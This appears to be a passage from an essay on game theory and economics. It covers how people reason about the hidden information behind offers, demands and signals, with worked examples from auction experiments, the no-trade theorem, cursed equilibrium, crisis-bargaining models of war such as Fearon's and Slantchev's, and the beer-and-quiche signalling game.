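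These bidders may have misjudged the owner or had trouble with the reasoning itself. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) tested this by removing the owner. Participants saw 100 cards face down on a screen, worth 0 to 99, and made a bid before picking one. If the bid was at least the card's value, they paid the bid and received 1.5 times the value. Average bids ranged from 29 to 39 across versions, which was lower than the usual 50 to 75 but still lost money on average, and they changed little over 30 rounds. Participants may have bid above zero only because bidding zero was boring, so Charness and Levin also tried cards worth 20 to 119, for which the best bid is 40. More than 80 percent of bids were too high.

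Charness and Levin then simplified the task to 50 cards worth 0 and 50 worth 99. The only sensible bids are now 0 and 99, and a bid of 99 has an even chance of winning 49.50 or losing 99. Most participants saw that bidding anything in between was pointless. Yet they bid zero only 30 to 59 percent of the time, depending on the order of the tasks and the detail of the instructions. When Charness and Levin offered other people the same choices as plain lotteries, 39 out of 46 chose the safe one, so a taste for gambling can't explain most of the high bids. They conclude that people struggle to reason about what a future event, such as a successful bid, would imply, even when there is no opponent to misjudge.

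### The winner's curse

The name for this mistake, the winner's curse, comes from auctions. In 1971, three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why oil companies had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. If several companies estimate the value of the same field, the one that overestimates it most is likely to win the auction. Winning is bad news about the field because it means everyone else thought it was worth less. Bazerman and Samuelson reproduced the effect with jars of coins worth \$8 each. Their students guessed \$5.13 on average, but the average winning bid was \$10.01.

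The evidence for the winner's curse in real oil leases is mixed. Thaler cites one analysis of 1,223 leases that found an average loss of \$192,128 per lease. Another, which used different assumptions about prices and costs, found that the companies made money overall, though 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have made more by bidding less. Professional experience may protect bidders only in their own trade. When experimenters recruited managers from construction firms, which regularly bid for contracts, the managers suffered from the winner's curse as badly as students did. The experimenters think the managers had learned rules of thumb for building contracts that didn't work in the laboratory. If so, an adversary could take away an expert's protection just by changing the setting.

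### When the informed side names the price

In Samuelson and Bazerman's problem, the owner can only accept or refuse the buyer's offer. If the owner names the price instead, the price can be a costly signal, as education is in Spence's model. Asking for more makes the buyer more likely to refuse, and a refusal hurts the owner of a poor company more, because that owner would gain more from selling at the same price.

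Suppose the company is worth at least 20 to its owner and everything else stays the same. In one equilibrium, every owner asks exactly what the company is worth to the buyer, and the buyer accepts a price $p$ with probability $(30/p)^3$. An owner who values the company at 20 asks 30, always sells, and gains 10. Asking 60 would bring a gain of 40, but the buyer would accept only one time in eight, so the average gain would be 5. An owner who values the company at 40 does best by asking 60. The buyer can infer exactly what the company is worth from the price, but few of the better companies are sold. An owner who values the company at 100 asks 150 and sells less than one time in a hundred.

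This arrangement depends on the buyer sometimes refusing, even though refusing earns the buyer nothing because every purchase breaks even. If the buyer accepted 60 half the time instead of one time in eight, the owner of a company worth 20 to its owner would also ask 60 and gain 20 on average, while the buyer would pay 60 for something worth 30 to the buyer. A seller who can predict how often the buyer accepts each price will find such mistakes. Samuelson and Bazerman's human sellers did not fully use their advantage when they could set the price.

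The side that names the price can also suffer from adverse selection. *No Trade* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2007) gave a seller and a buyer one private number each, between 0 and 100. In one version, the asset was worth the average of the two numbers to both players. The seller named a price, and the buyer accepted 32 percent of the time. If the buyers had accepted every price, the sellers would have gained 13.9 per offer. Because the buyers chose which offers to accept, the sellers instead lost 4.6 per sale. Across six versions of the game, players traded between 17 and 32 percent of the time. Sellers lost money on their sales in five of the six, and there was little sign of learning.

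### The no-trade theorem

If the players in this game were fully rational, they would never trade. If they sometimes traded at a certain price, there would be a seller with the highest number among those who ask that price and a buyer with the lowest number among those who accept it. This buyer accepts only if the asset is worth more than the price on average across the sellers who ask it, so it must be worth more than the price when the seller is the one with the highest number. That seller asks the price only if the asset is worth less than the price on average across the buyers who accept it, so it must be worth less when the buyer is the one with the lowest number. When these two trade, the asset would have to be worth both more and less than the price, which is impossible.

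*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves a much more general result from four assumptions. Before any private information arrives, the traders have already made every deal that could benefit some of them without hurting others. None of them enjoys risk for its own sake. They agree about how to interpret new evidence, even if they started with different opinions. When they trade, it is common knowledge that everyone involved finds the trade acceptable, which means that they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on. Under these assumptions, private information can never lead to a trade that anyone strictly prefers to not trading. If all the traders dislike risk, they don't trade at all.

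The proof depends on what the traders could have done before the information arrived. If they would all be willing to make a certain trade in some situation, and at least one would gain from it, they could have signed a contract beforehand to make that trade if the situation arose. That contract would have benefited someone and hurt nobody, but under the first assumption they had already made all such deals.

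Common knowledge is a demanding assumption, as Milgrom and Stokey show with a bet between two people, who can go by the names of Anna and Ben. If a certain event happens, Ben pays Anna a dollar, and if it doesn't, Anna pays Ben a dollar. There is some evidence about the event, which takes one of five values:

| Value of the evidence | Probability of this value and the event | Probability of this value and no event |
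|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Anna can't tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, and Ben can't tell 2 from 3 or 4 from 5. If the value is 3, Anna knows only that it is 3 or 4, and she thinks she has a two-thirds chance of winning. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3 and thinks he has the same chance, so they bet if neither reasons any further.

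Reasoning one step further doesn't change Anna's decision. She works out that Ben would accept the bet at both 3 and 4, so she learns nothing from his acceptance and still bets. She has to consider situations she knows have not occurred. If the value were 1, Ben would know it and refuse. So if Anna ever sees "1 or 2" and Ben accepts, the value must be 2, where she would probably lose, and she should refuse. By the same reasoning, Ben should refuse whenever he sees "4 or 5". So if Anna sees "3 or 4" and Ben accepts, the value must be 3, where the bet is exactly even and even a slight dislike of risk would make her refuse.

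*Unveiling the Failure of Positive Selection* (Chang, Kim and Lim, 2024) reports a two-round bargaining experiment that required up to three layers of inference about an informed buyer. Only a few participants reasoned as the theory predicts.

Milgrom and Stokey also prove that prices can change to reveal everything the traders know, even though nobody trades. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that their argument leaves out how prices form, because it assumes that every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price. This objection matters even more when one trader is more capable than the other, because only one of them may be able to do the calculation.

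### Good reasons to trade with someone who knows more

Most trades have some motive besides private information, which violates Milgrom and Stokey's first assumption. In another version of Samuelson and Bazerman's problem, the company is worth exactly 30 more to the bidder than to the owner, perhaps because it suits the bidder's tastes or other businesses. If a bid of $b$ succeeds, the company is worth $b/2+30$ to the bidder on average, so any bid below 60 is profitable on average. The best bid is 30, which the owner accepts 30 percent of the time and which earns the bidder an average of 15 when accepted. Acceptance is still just as bad a sign about the company, but the gain from trade outweighs it. A bid of 30 also can't lose money, whatever strategy the owner uses, because the company is always worth at least 30 to the bidder.

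People may differ in the risks they can bear. An insurer probably knows more than a homeowner about how often houses burn down. If it offers insurance for \$1,200 a year, the homeowner can infer that it expects to pay out less than that. The homeowner may be right to buy anyway, since a fire would ruin the household but hardly affect the insurer. The homeowner may even learn from the offer about a danger they had never considered.

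Sometimes the other side sells because it needs the money. Take the original company problem, at a price of 60, and suppose that some owners are in debt and have to sell whatever the company is worth. Their companies are worth 75 on average to the buyer. If these owners make up more than three eighths of all owners, the buyer's profits from them exceed the losses on the other sellers. They protect the buyer much as noise traders protect a market maker, so every other owner would like to look like one of them. Any owner can claim to be in debt, so the buyer needs evidence that is hard to fake.

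An offer from a better-informed seller can be worth taking if the buyer's own gain from the trade is larger than the loss implied by the seller's willingness to trade. A capable adversary may disguise its motives well, but it can't as easily fake the buyer's own reasons for wanting the trade.

### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, described the winner's curse as a general error of inference. Their players correctly predict how often others will take each action, but underrate how far those actions depend on what the others know. A number $\chi$ between 0 and 1 measures the error. If Bayes' rule gives a posterior $\mu(t;s)$ for type $t$ after move $s$, and the prior is $p(t)$, a cursed player believes

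$$\hat\mu(t;s)=(1-\chi)\,\mu(t;s)+\chi\,p(t)$$

With $\chi=0$ the player updates by Bayes' rule, and with $\chi=1$ the player is "fully cursed" and learns nothing from the move. Keeping the prior, as Grünwald advises, doesn't protect a bidder, who has money at stake only if the bid is accepted.

Eyster and Rabin describe a car for sale at \$1,000. It is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth \$2,000 to the seller and \$3,000 to the buyer. The seller will accept that price only for a lemon. A cursed buyer thinks that a car for sale is good with probability $\chi/2$, so expects it to be worth $1{,}500\chi$ and buys it if $\chi$ is more than 2/3. In the company problem, a fully cursed bidder knows that higher bids succeed more often but thinks that any company is worth 75 on average, and so bids 37.50.

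Cursed bidders can also bid too little. Eyster and Rabin use their model to explain an experiment by Holt and Sherman, who varied the range of the company's possible values and kept it worth 1.5 times as much to the bidder:

| Value to the owner | Best bid | Fully cursed bid | Average bid in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.03 |
| 1.5 to 6 | 3 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

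In the last row, raising the bid is profitable because a higher bid attracts better companies. Cursed bidders miss this and bid too low. Overenthusiasm would have raised bids in every row, so the low bids here are good evidence of a mistake about selection. However, the average bids in the last two rows are even further from the best bid than a fully cursed bidder's would be. The same is true of the usual bids of 50 to 75 in the company problem.

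Charness and Levin's cards are also hard for the theory to explain, because it is about other players and the cards involve none. Even if the computer counts as a player, a cursed bidder should bid zero when the cards are worth 0 or 99, but many participants bid 99. Eyster and Rabin suggest that people may fail to look for a connection between whether a bid succeeds and the value of what it wins, which could happen with cards as well as with sellers. Their formula seems to describe a real pattern but probably doesn't fully explain its cause.

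### When the informed side can predict the bidder

Once the bidder in the company problem has made an offer, predicting how the bidder thinks doesn't help the owner, who does best to accept any offer above the company's value. The bidder's inference from an acceptance therefore holds however capable the owner is, as long as the owner wants money and knows what the company is worth.

Prediction becomes useful when the informed side can decide what the bidder sees. Eyster and Rabin show that a seller with many cursed bidders would rather not commit to revealing all the information about the goods, because doing so would stop them from overbidding. They find a similar effect in elections, where rational voters assume the worst about a candidate who keeps quiet about the past, but cursed voters don't, so a candidate with a moderately bad record can safely say nothing.

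A player can also profit from prediction without knowing more than the other player. In Milgrom and Stokey's bet, Anna and Ben have equally good evidence, and they break even on average if each considers only their own. Suppose Ben reasons this way and Anna knows it. She bets when she sees "3 or 4" and refuses when she sees "1 or 2", although her own evidence slightly favours betting then too. She wins an average of 10 cents from Ben every time someone proposes the bet, and all of this gain comes from the capability gap.

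A seller who can predict a buyer's mistakes can offer only the goods the buyer overvalues. Suppose every item is worth 100, but the buyer thinks half are worth 80 and the other half 120. The buyer's estimates are right on average, and a test on randomly chosen items would confirm this. But the seller offers only items from the overvalued half, at 119 each, and the buyer loses 19 on every purchase. A buyer who suspects this should ask why the seller wants to make this sale at this price, and refuse if the only plausible reason is the buyer's own mistake.

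## What do demands and threats reveal in a crisis?

A buyer who distrusts an offer can walk away, but a government that refuses a rival's demand may have to fight, so it needs to know how far the rival would go. Most later work on this problem starts from a model that Fearon (1995) developed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* to explain why governments fight at all when both lose something by fighting.

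Two states dispute a province worth 100. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, the winner takes the whole province, and fighting costs each side 20. War is therefore worth 30 to each of them, and both prefer any division that gives each side more than 30. More generally, if state A wins with probability $p$ and the two sides' costs are $c_A$ and $c_B$, measured as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace to war whenever A's share $x$ satisfies

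$$p-c_A<x<p+c_B$$

This bargaining range is as wide as the two costs added together. If A's chance of winning rose to 80 percent, the range would move from 30–70 to 60–100 without shrinking. The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide the prize or compensate each other with something else. Fearon thinks that few disputes are truly indivisible, and mentions Mafia bosses who shared out construction contracts by lottery.

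Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments may still fight. They may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, or they may have private knowledge about their strength or resolve (their willingness to fight) and a motive to misstate it. For example, if each side were certain it would win, each would insist on at least 80, and no division would satisfy both. Rational governments with the same information wouldn't disagree about who would win, so at least one must know something the other doesn't. If they shared what they knew, they could find a deal that both prefer to war. But each side also wants the best deal it can get, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength or resolve.

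### The risky demand

Take the same province, and let both sides agree that each has an even chance of winning. A doesn't know how much a war would cost B, and thinks that any figure from 0 to 40 is equally likely. A makes a single demand, which B must accept or fight. A demand for 50 is safe. If A demands $50+t$, B fights whenever its costs are below $t$, which happens with probability $t/40$. A therefore expects

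$$\left(1-\frac{t}{40}\right)(50+t)+\frac{t}{40}\times 30=50+\frac{t}{2}-\frac{t^2}{40}$$

A's expected payoff is highest at $t=10$, where it demands 60, runs a 25 percent risk of war and expects 52.5 instead of the safe 50. If war cost A only 4 instead of 20, it would demand 68 and run a 45 percent risk. B fights only when its costs are low, so A learns from a refusal that they are low, but only once the war has started.

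B could try to prevent this by announcing that its costs are close to zero. But if A lowered its demand in response, every B would make that announcement, whatever its actual costs. Fearon proves that when B's statements don't themselves affect either side's payoffs and A doesn't pick its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

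In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This was true, but Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing, and the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he hid how firmly it supported Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. As a result, Fearon suggests, Britain may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

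Private knowledge about strength played a similar part in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew what its own reformed army could do. It repeatedly offered compromises, but the Russians thought it was too weak to attack and would have to settle for less. Japan could hardly have shown them evidence of its strength without giving away military secrets.

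Fearon knew of no clear case in which an adversary's tough bargaining had led leaders to conclude that it was militarily stronger than they had thought, though they often revised their views of its resolve. He suggests that disagreements about strength may arise more because it is hard to judge how a war would go than because states keep secrets. If so, a firm demand may be better evidence of what an adversary would fight for than of how well it would fight.

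### Sunk costs and tied hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a leader can make a state's threats more believable. The first is sinking costs, which means spending something that can't be recovered whatever happens next, such as the money needed to mobilise troops. The second is tying hands, which means arranging to suffer later if the threat isn't carried out, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish the leader for breaking.

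If a government spends 15 on fortifying a disputed island and has no other reason to build there, the island must be worth at least 15 to it. But this doesn't prove that it would fight. A government that values the island at 30 and would lose 50 by fighting might also spend 15 to frighten a rival away. To rule out this kind of bluff, the spending has to exceed 30, the most the bluffer could gain.

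A president who promises on television to defend the island loses nothing by the promise if it is kept. Suppose that, before the promise, fighting was worse for the president by 10 than giving up the island. If the president would lose 15 in public standing by breaking the promise, fighting is now the better choice. The promise is therefore good evidence of what the president will now do, but poor evidence of how much the island mattered beforehand. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands in this way than by sending signals whose expense comes up front, such as mobilizing troops, even though tying their hands makes war more likely. They never bluff with either kind of signal.

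Real military moves often cost a state money whether or not it fights, and also make fighting more attractive by improving its chances in a war. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* by Slantchev (2005) points out that mobilising troops has both effects. Once a model includes them, bluffing becomes possible in equilibrium, so even an expensive mobilisation may not prove that a state was willing to fight.

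A signal may also require less of its sender than the observer thinks, like Spence's diploma. A leader can word a promise so vaguely that breaking it would do the leader little harm, and an army that looks expensive may consist partly of dummies, like the one the Allies invented before D-Day.

### Why a strong state might ask for little

In the autumn of 1950, American forces in Korea were about to advance into the North, and their government wanted to know whether China would intervene. China had not visibly mobilised its economy or prepared Beijing for air raids. Its warnings came through the state press and a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. In late November, American commanders estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced 440,000 United Nations troops. In fact, China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea over mountain roads, under orders to hide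 by day and to stand still if an aircraft appeared. Their counter-attack defeated an American-led offensive meant to end the war by Christmas.

An openly deployed army might have deterred the Americans. Slantchev (2009), in *Feigning Weakness*, explains why a strong state that would prefer a good deal to a war may still hide its strength. In the model, a challenger knows whether it is strong or weak and makes a single demand. The defender accepts or refuses. If it refuses, there is a war, and the defender must decide whether to make extra preparations for it. With a prize worth 100, the challenger's chances of winning might be:

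| Challenger | Against an unprepared defender | Against a prepared defender |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 60% |
| Weak | 20% | 15% |

War subtracts 5 from each side's payoff, and preparing subtracts another 10 from the defender's. Before that 10 is subtracted, preparing gains the defender an average of 30 against a strong challenger and only 5 against a weak one. Preparing is therefore worthwhile only if the defender thinks the challenger is more than 20 percent likely to be strong. At the start, the defender thinks strong and weak are equally likely.

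A strong challenger now has two conflicting wishes. It wants the defender to think it strong while they are bargaining, so that the defender concedes more, and to think it weak if they end up fighting. In Slantchev's "feint equilibrium", it resolves the conflict by pretending to be weak some of the time. With the numbers above, a weak challenger always demands 39. A strong one demands 75 three quarters of the time and 39 the rest of the time. After a demand for 39, the defender's posterior is

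$$P(\text{strong}\mid 39)=\frac{0.5\times 0.25}{0.5\times 0.25+0.5\times 1}=0.2$$

This is just low enough that the defender doesn't prepare. It refuses the demand for 39 in, say, 40 percent of cases and fights unprepared. After a demand for 75, it knows that the challenger is strong. It refuses 88 percent of the time and prepares.

Neither side can gain by changing its strategy. A strong challenger that demands 75 gets it 12 percent of the time and otherwise faces a prepared defender in a fight worth 55 to it, so it expects 57.4. If it demands 39, it gets that 60 percent of the time and otherwise faces an unprepared defender in a fight worth 85 to it, so it also expects 57.4. A weak challenger expects 29.4 from demanding 39 and 17.8 from demanding 75. After either demand, the defender expects the same from accepting as from fighting, so it is willing to sometimes accept and sometimes fight.

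The modest demand lowers the probability that the challenger is strong from 50 to 20 percent, but it doesn't prove weakness. In this example, a strong challenger hopes for a refusal, because 39 is worth less to it than a war, even against a prepared defender. With other numbers, the defender always accepts the modest demand, and the strong challenger makes it because it prefers a safe, smaller gain to a larger demand that risks war.

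A bigger advantage from surprise makes feints less common, because the defender has more to lose from being caught unprepared and so takes precautions at a lower level of suspicion. If a strong challenger's chance of beating an unprepared defender rose from 90 to 95 percent, it would pretend to be weak 20 percent of the time instead of 25. If preparing reduced the defender's payoff by 12 instead of 10, the share of feints would rise to 39 percent.

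A challenger who feigns weakness also makes it harder for itself to learn how strong the defender is. Normally, a defender's willingness to run great risks gives the challenger reason to think the defender is strong. But a challenger who has deliberately made the defender overconfident can't treat the defender's boldness as evidence of strength. Both sides may then go to war expecting to do well.

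Slantchev acknowledges that war may already have been unavoidable by November 1950. The model shows that China could have rationally hidden its preparations even if it would have preferred to deter the Americans, but it doesn't establish that Mao reasoned this way. It also shows that the Americans couldn't safely treat the lack of visible preparations as evidence that China would stay out.

### Handicaps

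A state may also give up a military advantage to prove that it can do without it. *Signaling Strength with Handicaps* (Reich 2022) begins with Abraham Lincoln's decision in July 1862 to delay the Emancipation Proclamation. Freeing slaves in Confederate territory was likely to help the Union by causing unrest behind enemy lines. But the Union had just suffered a series of defeats, and Secretary of State Seward warned that Britain and France, which were considering intervention, would see the proclamation as an act of desperation. Lincoln waited until after the Union victory at Antietam.

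In Reich's model, a state making a demand can reduce its own fighting power at the same time to signal its strength. The signal works if this handicap hurts weak states more, for example by lowering a strong state's chance of winning from 80 to 70 percent and a weak state's from 40 to 10. Stronger states then choose larger handicaps, and their opponents become more likely to give way. The opponents still sometimes fight, and this risk stops weak states from copying the signal.

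Slantchev's model uses the opposite assumption. An alert defender reduces a strong challenger's chances by 30 points and a weak one's by only 5, so a strong challenger has more to lose by revealing itself. An observer who sees an adversary holding back therefore needs to know whether holding back would hurt a strong state or a weak one more. The adversary may know this about its own forces much better than the observer does. Even in Lincoln's case, the effect of the signal is hard to judge, because British newspapers still mocked the proclamation when it came and two leading ministers renewed their calls for intervention.

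### What the size of a demand reveals

In 1859, Austria demanded that the Italian kingdom of Piedmont demobilise its army. Austria refused a compromise in which it would also pull its own troops back from the border, and the British ambassador concluded that it would accept no such compromise. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) argues that inferences like this can be rational even when making the demand has no downside in itself. By insisting on more, Austria gave up a deal that Piedmont was much more likely to accept.

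Trager's model has three possible settlements, which could be a small concession, half of a disputed province and nearly all of it. The challenger says what it wants, the target makes an offer, and the challenger decides whether to fight. Suppose war is worth 40 to every challenger, and that the settlements are worth:

| Challenger's resolve | Small concession | Half | Nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|
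| Low | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Medium | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| High | 10 | 30 | 90 |

The challenger doesn't know the target's resolve either. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the target would concede nearly everything to avoid war, a 60 percent chance that it would concede at most half, and a 30 percent chance that it would make only the small concession. If the challenger demands nearly everything, a target unwilling to concede that much expects a war anyway and offers only the small concession.

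A challenger with low resolve expects 54 from demanding nearly everything and 64 from demanding half. With medium resolve, the figures are 45 and 54. Only a challenger with high resolve does better by demanding nearly everything, so the target can be certain that this demand is serious. A challenger with low resolve demands half because it doesn't want to lose a good chance of getting it, not because it fears war, since it would never fight.

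Asking for half makes the challenger look less resolute. If 20 percent of challengers have low resolve and 40 percent each have medium and high, a demand for half raises the probability that the challenger would settle for the small concession from 20 to 33 percent. The challenger still asks for half because asking for more would probably get it less.

Demands can reveal a challenger's resolve under two conditions. A challenger that admits it would compromise must still gain something from the compromise, and larger demands must be less likely to succeed. In Fearon's model, if a state admits that its costs of war are high, its opponent pushes it until it is indifferent between giving in and fighting, so it has nothing to lose by exaggerating its resolve. In Trager's example, challengers with low resolve also exaggerate if 40 percent of targets would concede nearly everything and 30 percent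 would concede half, because they then expect 66 from the larger demand and 64 from the smaller.

The size of a demand can also show what a state wants. Before the ground war of 1991, Iraq offered to leave Kuwait within 21 days, but the United States insisted on seven, which was too fast for Iraq to withdraw its equipment. Accepting 21 days would have made a withdrawal much more likely, so by refusing, the United States showed that it wanted more than a withdrawal. One important American aim by then was to weaken the Iraqi army.

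When several issues are in dispute, a state can reveal its priorities by admitting what it cares about less. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) describes another of Trager's models, in which such an admission is believable because the state gives up the chance to win concessions on the lesser issue. In the 1960s, the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more credible.

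A state that makes no demand may still be willing to fight. A threat can lead the other side to arm, find allies or strike first. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, finds that purely verbal threats can convey information because of these reactions, but also that states willing to fight may prefer to keep quiet, which can lead to war.

### Good behaviour under constraint

Some states want to look less hostile than they are. A rising power that plans to overturn the existing order has good reason to cooperate while it is still weak, because stronger powers might otherwise act to stop its rise. Yoder argues that its cooperation is therefore a poor guide to what it will do once it is powerful.

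Suppose a benign rising state cooperates 95 percent of the time and a hostile one cooperates 90 percent of the time while others can still punish it. An observer who starts with even odds and sees the state cooperate will put the probability that it is benign at only 51 percent. If the established power withdrew from a region and hostile states then cooperated only 40 percent of the time, the same behaviour would raise that probability to 70 percent. Yoder describes such a withdrawal as one way to test a rising state's intentions. Another is to apply some containment whatever the rising state does, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending to be benign. Withdrawal is dangerous, though, and a hostile state that recognises it as a test may behave well for longer.

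Benign states may also find it too risky to prove that they are benign, since disarming would reassure a rival but expose them to everyone else. Even when a state behaves badly, its aims may be unclear. China's push for control in the South China Sea could be about natural resources, military power, trade routes or national identity, and these have very different implications for the United States. A hostile state can claim whichever motive sounds least threatening, as Nazi Germany did when it said that it wanted only to reunite Germans. A state can also seem more hostile than it is. In the late nineteenth century, the United States clashed with Britain over several issues in the Western Hemisphere, but once these were settled, the two countries' aims turned out to be largely compatible.

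### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) divides the evidence that states use into signals and indices. Signals, such as diplomatic notes, get their meaning from an understanding between the two sides, and a dishonest state can send them as easily as an honest one. Indices, such as the number of troops on a border, are evidence that the observer believes is tied to the adversary's real capabilities or intentions. Trager summarizes the distinction by saying that an adversary can manipulate signals but not indices.

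Jervis counts evidence as an index if the observer believes the adversary can't manipulate it, and the observer may be wrong. American commanders in 1950 treated the number of Chinese troops they could see as an index, but China could control that number by hiding its soldiers. An adversary who works out which indices an observer trusts knows where deception will be most effective.

Governments don't all trust the same signals. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses archives to study how Britain assessed Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations assessed the Soviet Union. Intelligence services relied mainly on the adversary's military forces, which they had the most experience measuring. Political leaders gave more weight to vivid information, especially their impressions from personal meetings, and sometimes ignored the costly signals that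 theorists consider most informative. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler and came away believing he could trust him. Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev helped persuade him, with much better reason, that Soviet aims were changing. Such impressions may contain real information, but a skilled liar can exploit a leader who relies on them.

### If the observer has the wrong equilibrium

The defender in the feint example knows how often strong challengers pretend to be weak. Suppose it instead believes that only weak challengers demand 39. It then expects to get 75 by fighting without preparation and only 61 by accepting, so it always refuses. A strong challenger who foresees this will always demand 39. The resulting war against an unprepared defender gives the challenger 85 and leaves the defender with 5, instead of the 61 it could have kept by accepting.

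The defender doesn't need this inference if the demand is small or large enough. It should accept any demand below 25, because even a war against a weak challenger would leave it with no more than 75. It should refuse any demand above 75, because it can expect at least 25 by preparing and fighting. The challenger can gain by manipulating the defender's beliefs only if the demand is between 25 and 75. These limits depend on the costs and chances of war, and on the challenger keeping the deal, but not on how often the challenger bluffs or feigns weakness.

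Like the bidder for a company, a state that makes a risky demand needs only a realistic estimate of its opponent's costs. It doesn't need to know how deeply the opponent reasons. But if there will be more disputes later, the opponent may refuse a demand it would otherwise accept, to look tougher next time.

An expensive signal can also be informative when the observer doesn't know which equilibrium the states are playing. A state that could gain at most 30 from a successful bluff has no reason to spend 40 on it, whatever it expects its rival to believe. But the observer has to be right about the cost and the possible gain, and has to know that the spending serves no other purpose.

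Trager's inference is more fragile because it depends on the challenger not knowing how much the target would concede. Suppose a more capable challenger can tell that the target would concede nearly everything to avoid war. Even with low resolve, it will then demand nearly everything and get 90 instead of 70. The target would therefore face the same demand whatever the challenger's resolve. If it still took the demand as proof of high resolve, it would be certain but right only 40 percent of the time.

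## What can be inferred from a move one cannot understand?

A more capable player may make a move that the observer thought no type of player would make. Bayes' rule then gives no answer, because it divides by the probability of the move, which the observer had put at zero. Game theorists usually handle this by asking which type of player could have had a reason to make the move.

### Beer and quiche

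The standard example is a joke about breakfast in Cho and Kreps (1987), *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*. A stranger is surly with probability 90 percent and otherwise a wimp. He orders beer or quiche, and a bully who sees the order decides whether to challenge him to a duel. The bully wants to fight wimps and leave surly men alone, and gets one point for choosing correctly. Surly men prefer beer and wimps prefer quiche. The preferred breakfast is worth 1 point to the stranger, and avoiding a duel is worth 2:

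| Stranger | Beer, no duel | Quiche, no duel | Beer, duel | Quiche, duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surly | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wimp | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In one equilibrium, everybody orders quiche. The bully learns nothing from the order and doesn't fight, since nine strangers in ten are surly. Surly men would rather have beer, but they order quiche because the bully would fight anyone who ordered beer, believing him to be probably a wimp. This belief is absurd, but nobody orders beer, so the bully never sees evidence against it.

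Cho and Kreps proposed the intuitive criterion to rule out such beliefs. Let $u^*(t)$ be what type $t$ gets in the equilibrium. After a surprising signal $s$, the observer should exclude type $t$ if

$$\max_a u(t,s,a) < u^*(t)$$

where $a$ can be any response that would make sense for the observer under some belief. In other words, the observer excludes every type that would have done worse by making this move than by sticking to the equilibrium, even if the observer had responded in the way that suited it best. A wimp already gets 3 from quiche and could get at most 2 from beer. A surly man gets 2 from quiche and could get 3 from beer. The bully should therefore conclude that a beer drinker is surly and leave him alone. Surly men will then order beer, and the equilibrium collapses.

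Another equilibrium, in which everybody orders beer, does pass the test. Only a wimp could hope to gain by switching to quiche, so the bully may fight anyone who orders it, and wimps stick to beer.

The criterion also settles much of the ambiguity in Spence's job market. In one of the equilibria described earlier, everybody got 0.4 units of education, which left less productive applicants with 1.1 and more productive ones with 1.3. Suppose an applicant gets one unit instead. A less productive applicant would be left with at most 1, which is worse than 1.1, so this applicant must be more productive. The employer should therefore pay 2, which leaves the applicant with 1.5, and the equilibrium breaks down. With two types of applicant, the only remaining equilibrium has the more productive separate themselves with as little education as possible. Wolitzky shows that the argument can fail with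 three or more types, and describes stricter tests that theorists have devised for such cases.

Cho and Kreps justified their criterion with an imaginary speech in which the beer drinker tells the bully, "You should believe that I'm surly, because a wimp would have no reason to do this." According to the Stiglitz critique, the game should include any such speech and what people infer from it. Once everyone knows that beer counts as proof of surliness, wimps have a good reason to order it too. If only 10 percent of strangers are wimps, this doesn't hurt the bully, because he shouldn't fight a random stranger anyway. But if 60 percent were wimps, a bully who always trusted beer would let them all escape. He would choose correctly 40 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if he ignored breakfast and fought everybody.

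Wolitzky also describes work by Drew Fudenberg and Kevin He in which observers can interpret surprising moves without any speech. In a large population, newcomers try every move now and then, and observers learn from experience which types tend to make each one. This requires many senders, as does the learning of Spence's employer.

### Forward induction

The intuitive criterion belongs to a family of arguments called forward induction, in which the observer explains a surprising move by supposing that the mover had a sensible plan. Battigalli's *Rationalization in Signaling Games* (2006) applies this idea without assuming equilibrium. In its simplest example, the sender can take a certain payoff of 1 or continue and let the receiver choose between "up" and "down". Continuing always leaves the sender with less than 1 in one state of the world, but in the other it is worthwhile if the sender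 thinks the receiver is at least 50 percent likely to choose "up". A receiver who knows the sender's payoffs and is confident that the sender is rational can therefore infer the second state when the sender continues, without needing a prior or an assumed strategy.

Battigalli then works through the breakfast game, assuming only that the bully starts out thinking the stranger is probably surly and never takes beer as stronger evidence of a wimp than quiche. The bully will never fight beer drinkers while sparing quiche eaters, so surly men have no reason to eat quiche. Quiche therefore proves that a stranger is a wimp, and wimps who foresee this choose beer.

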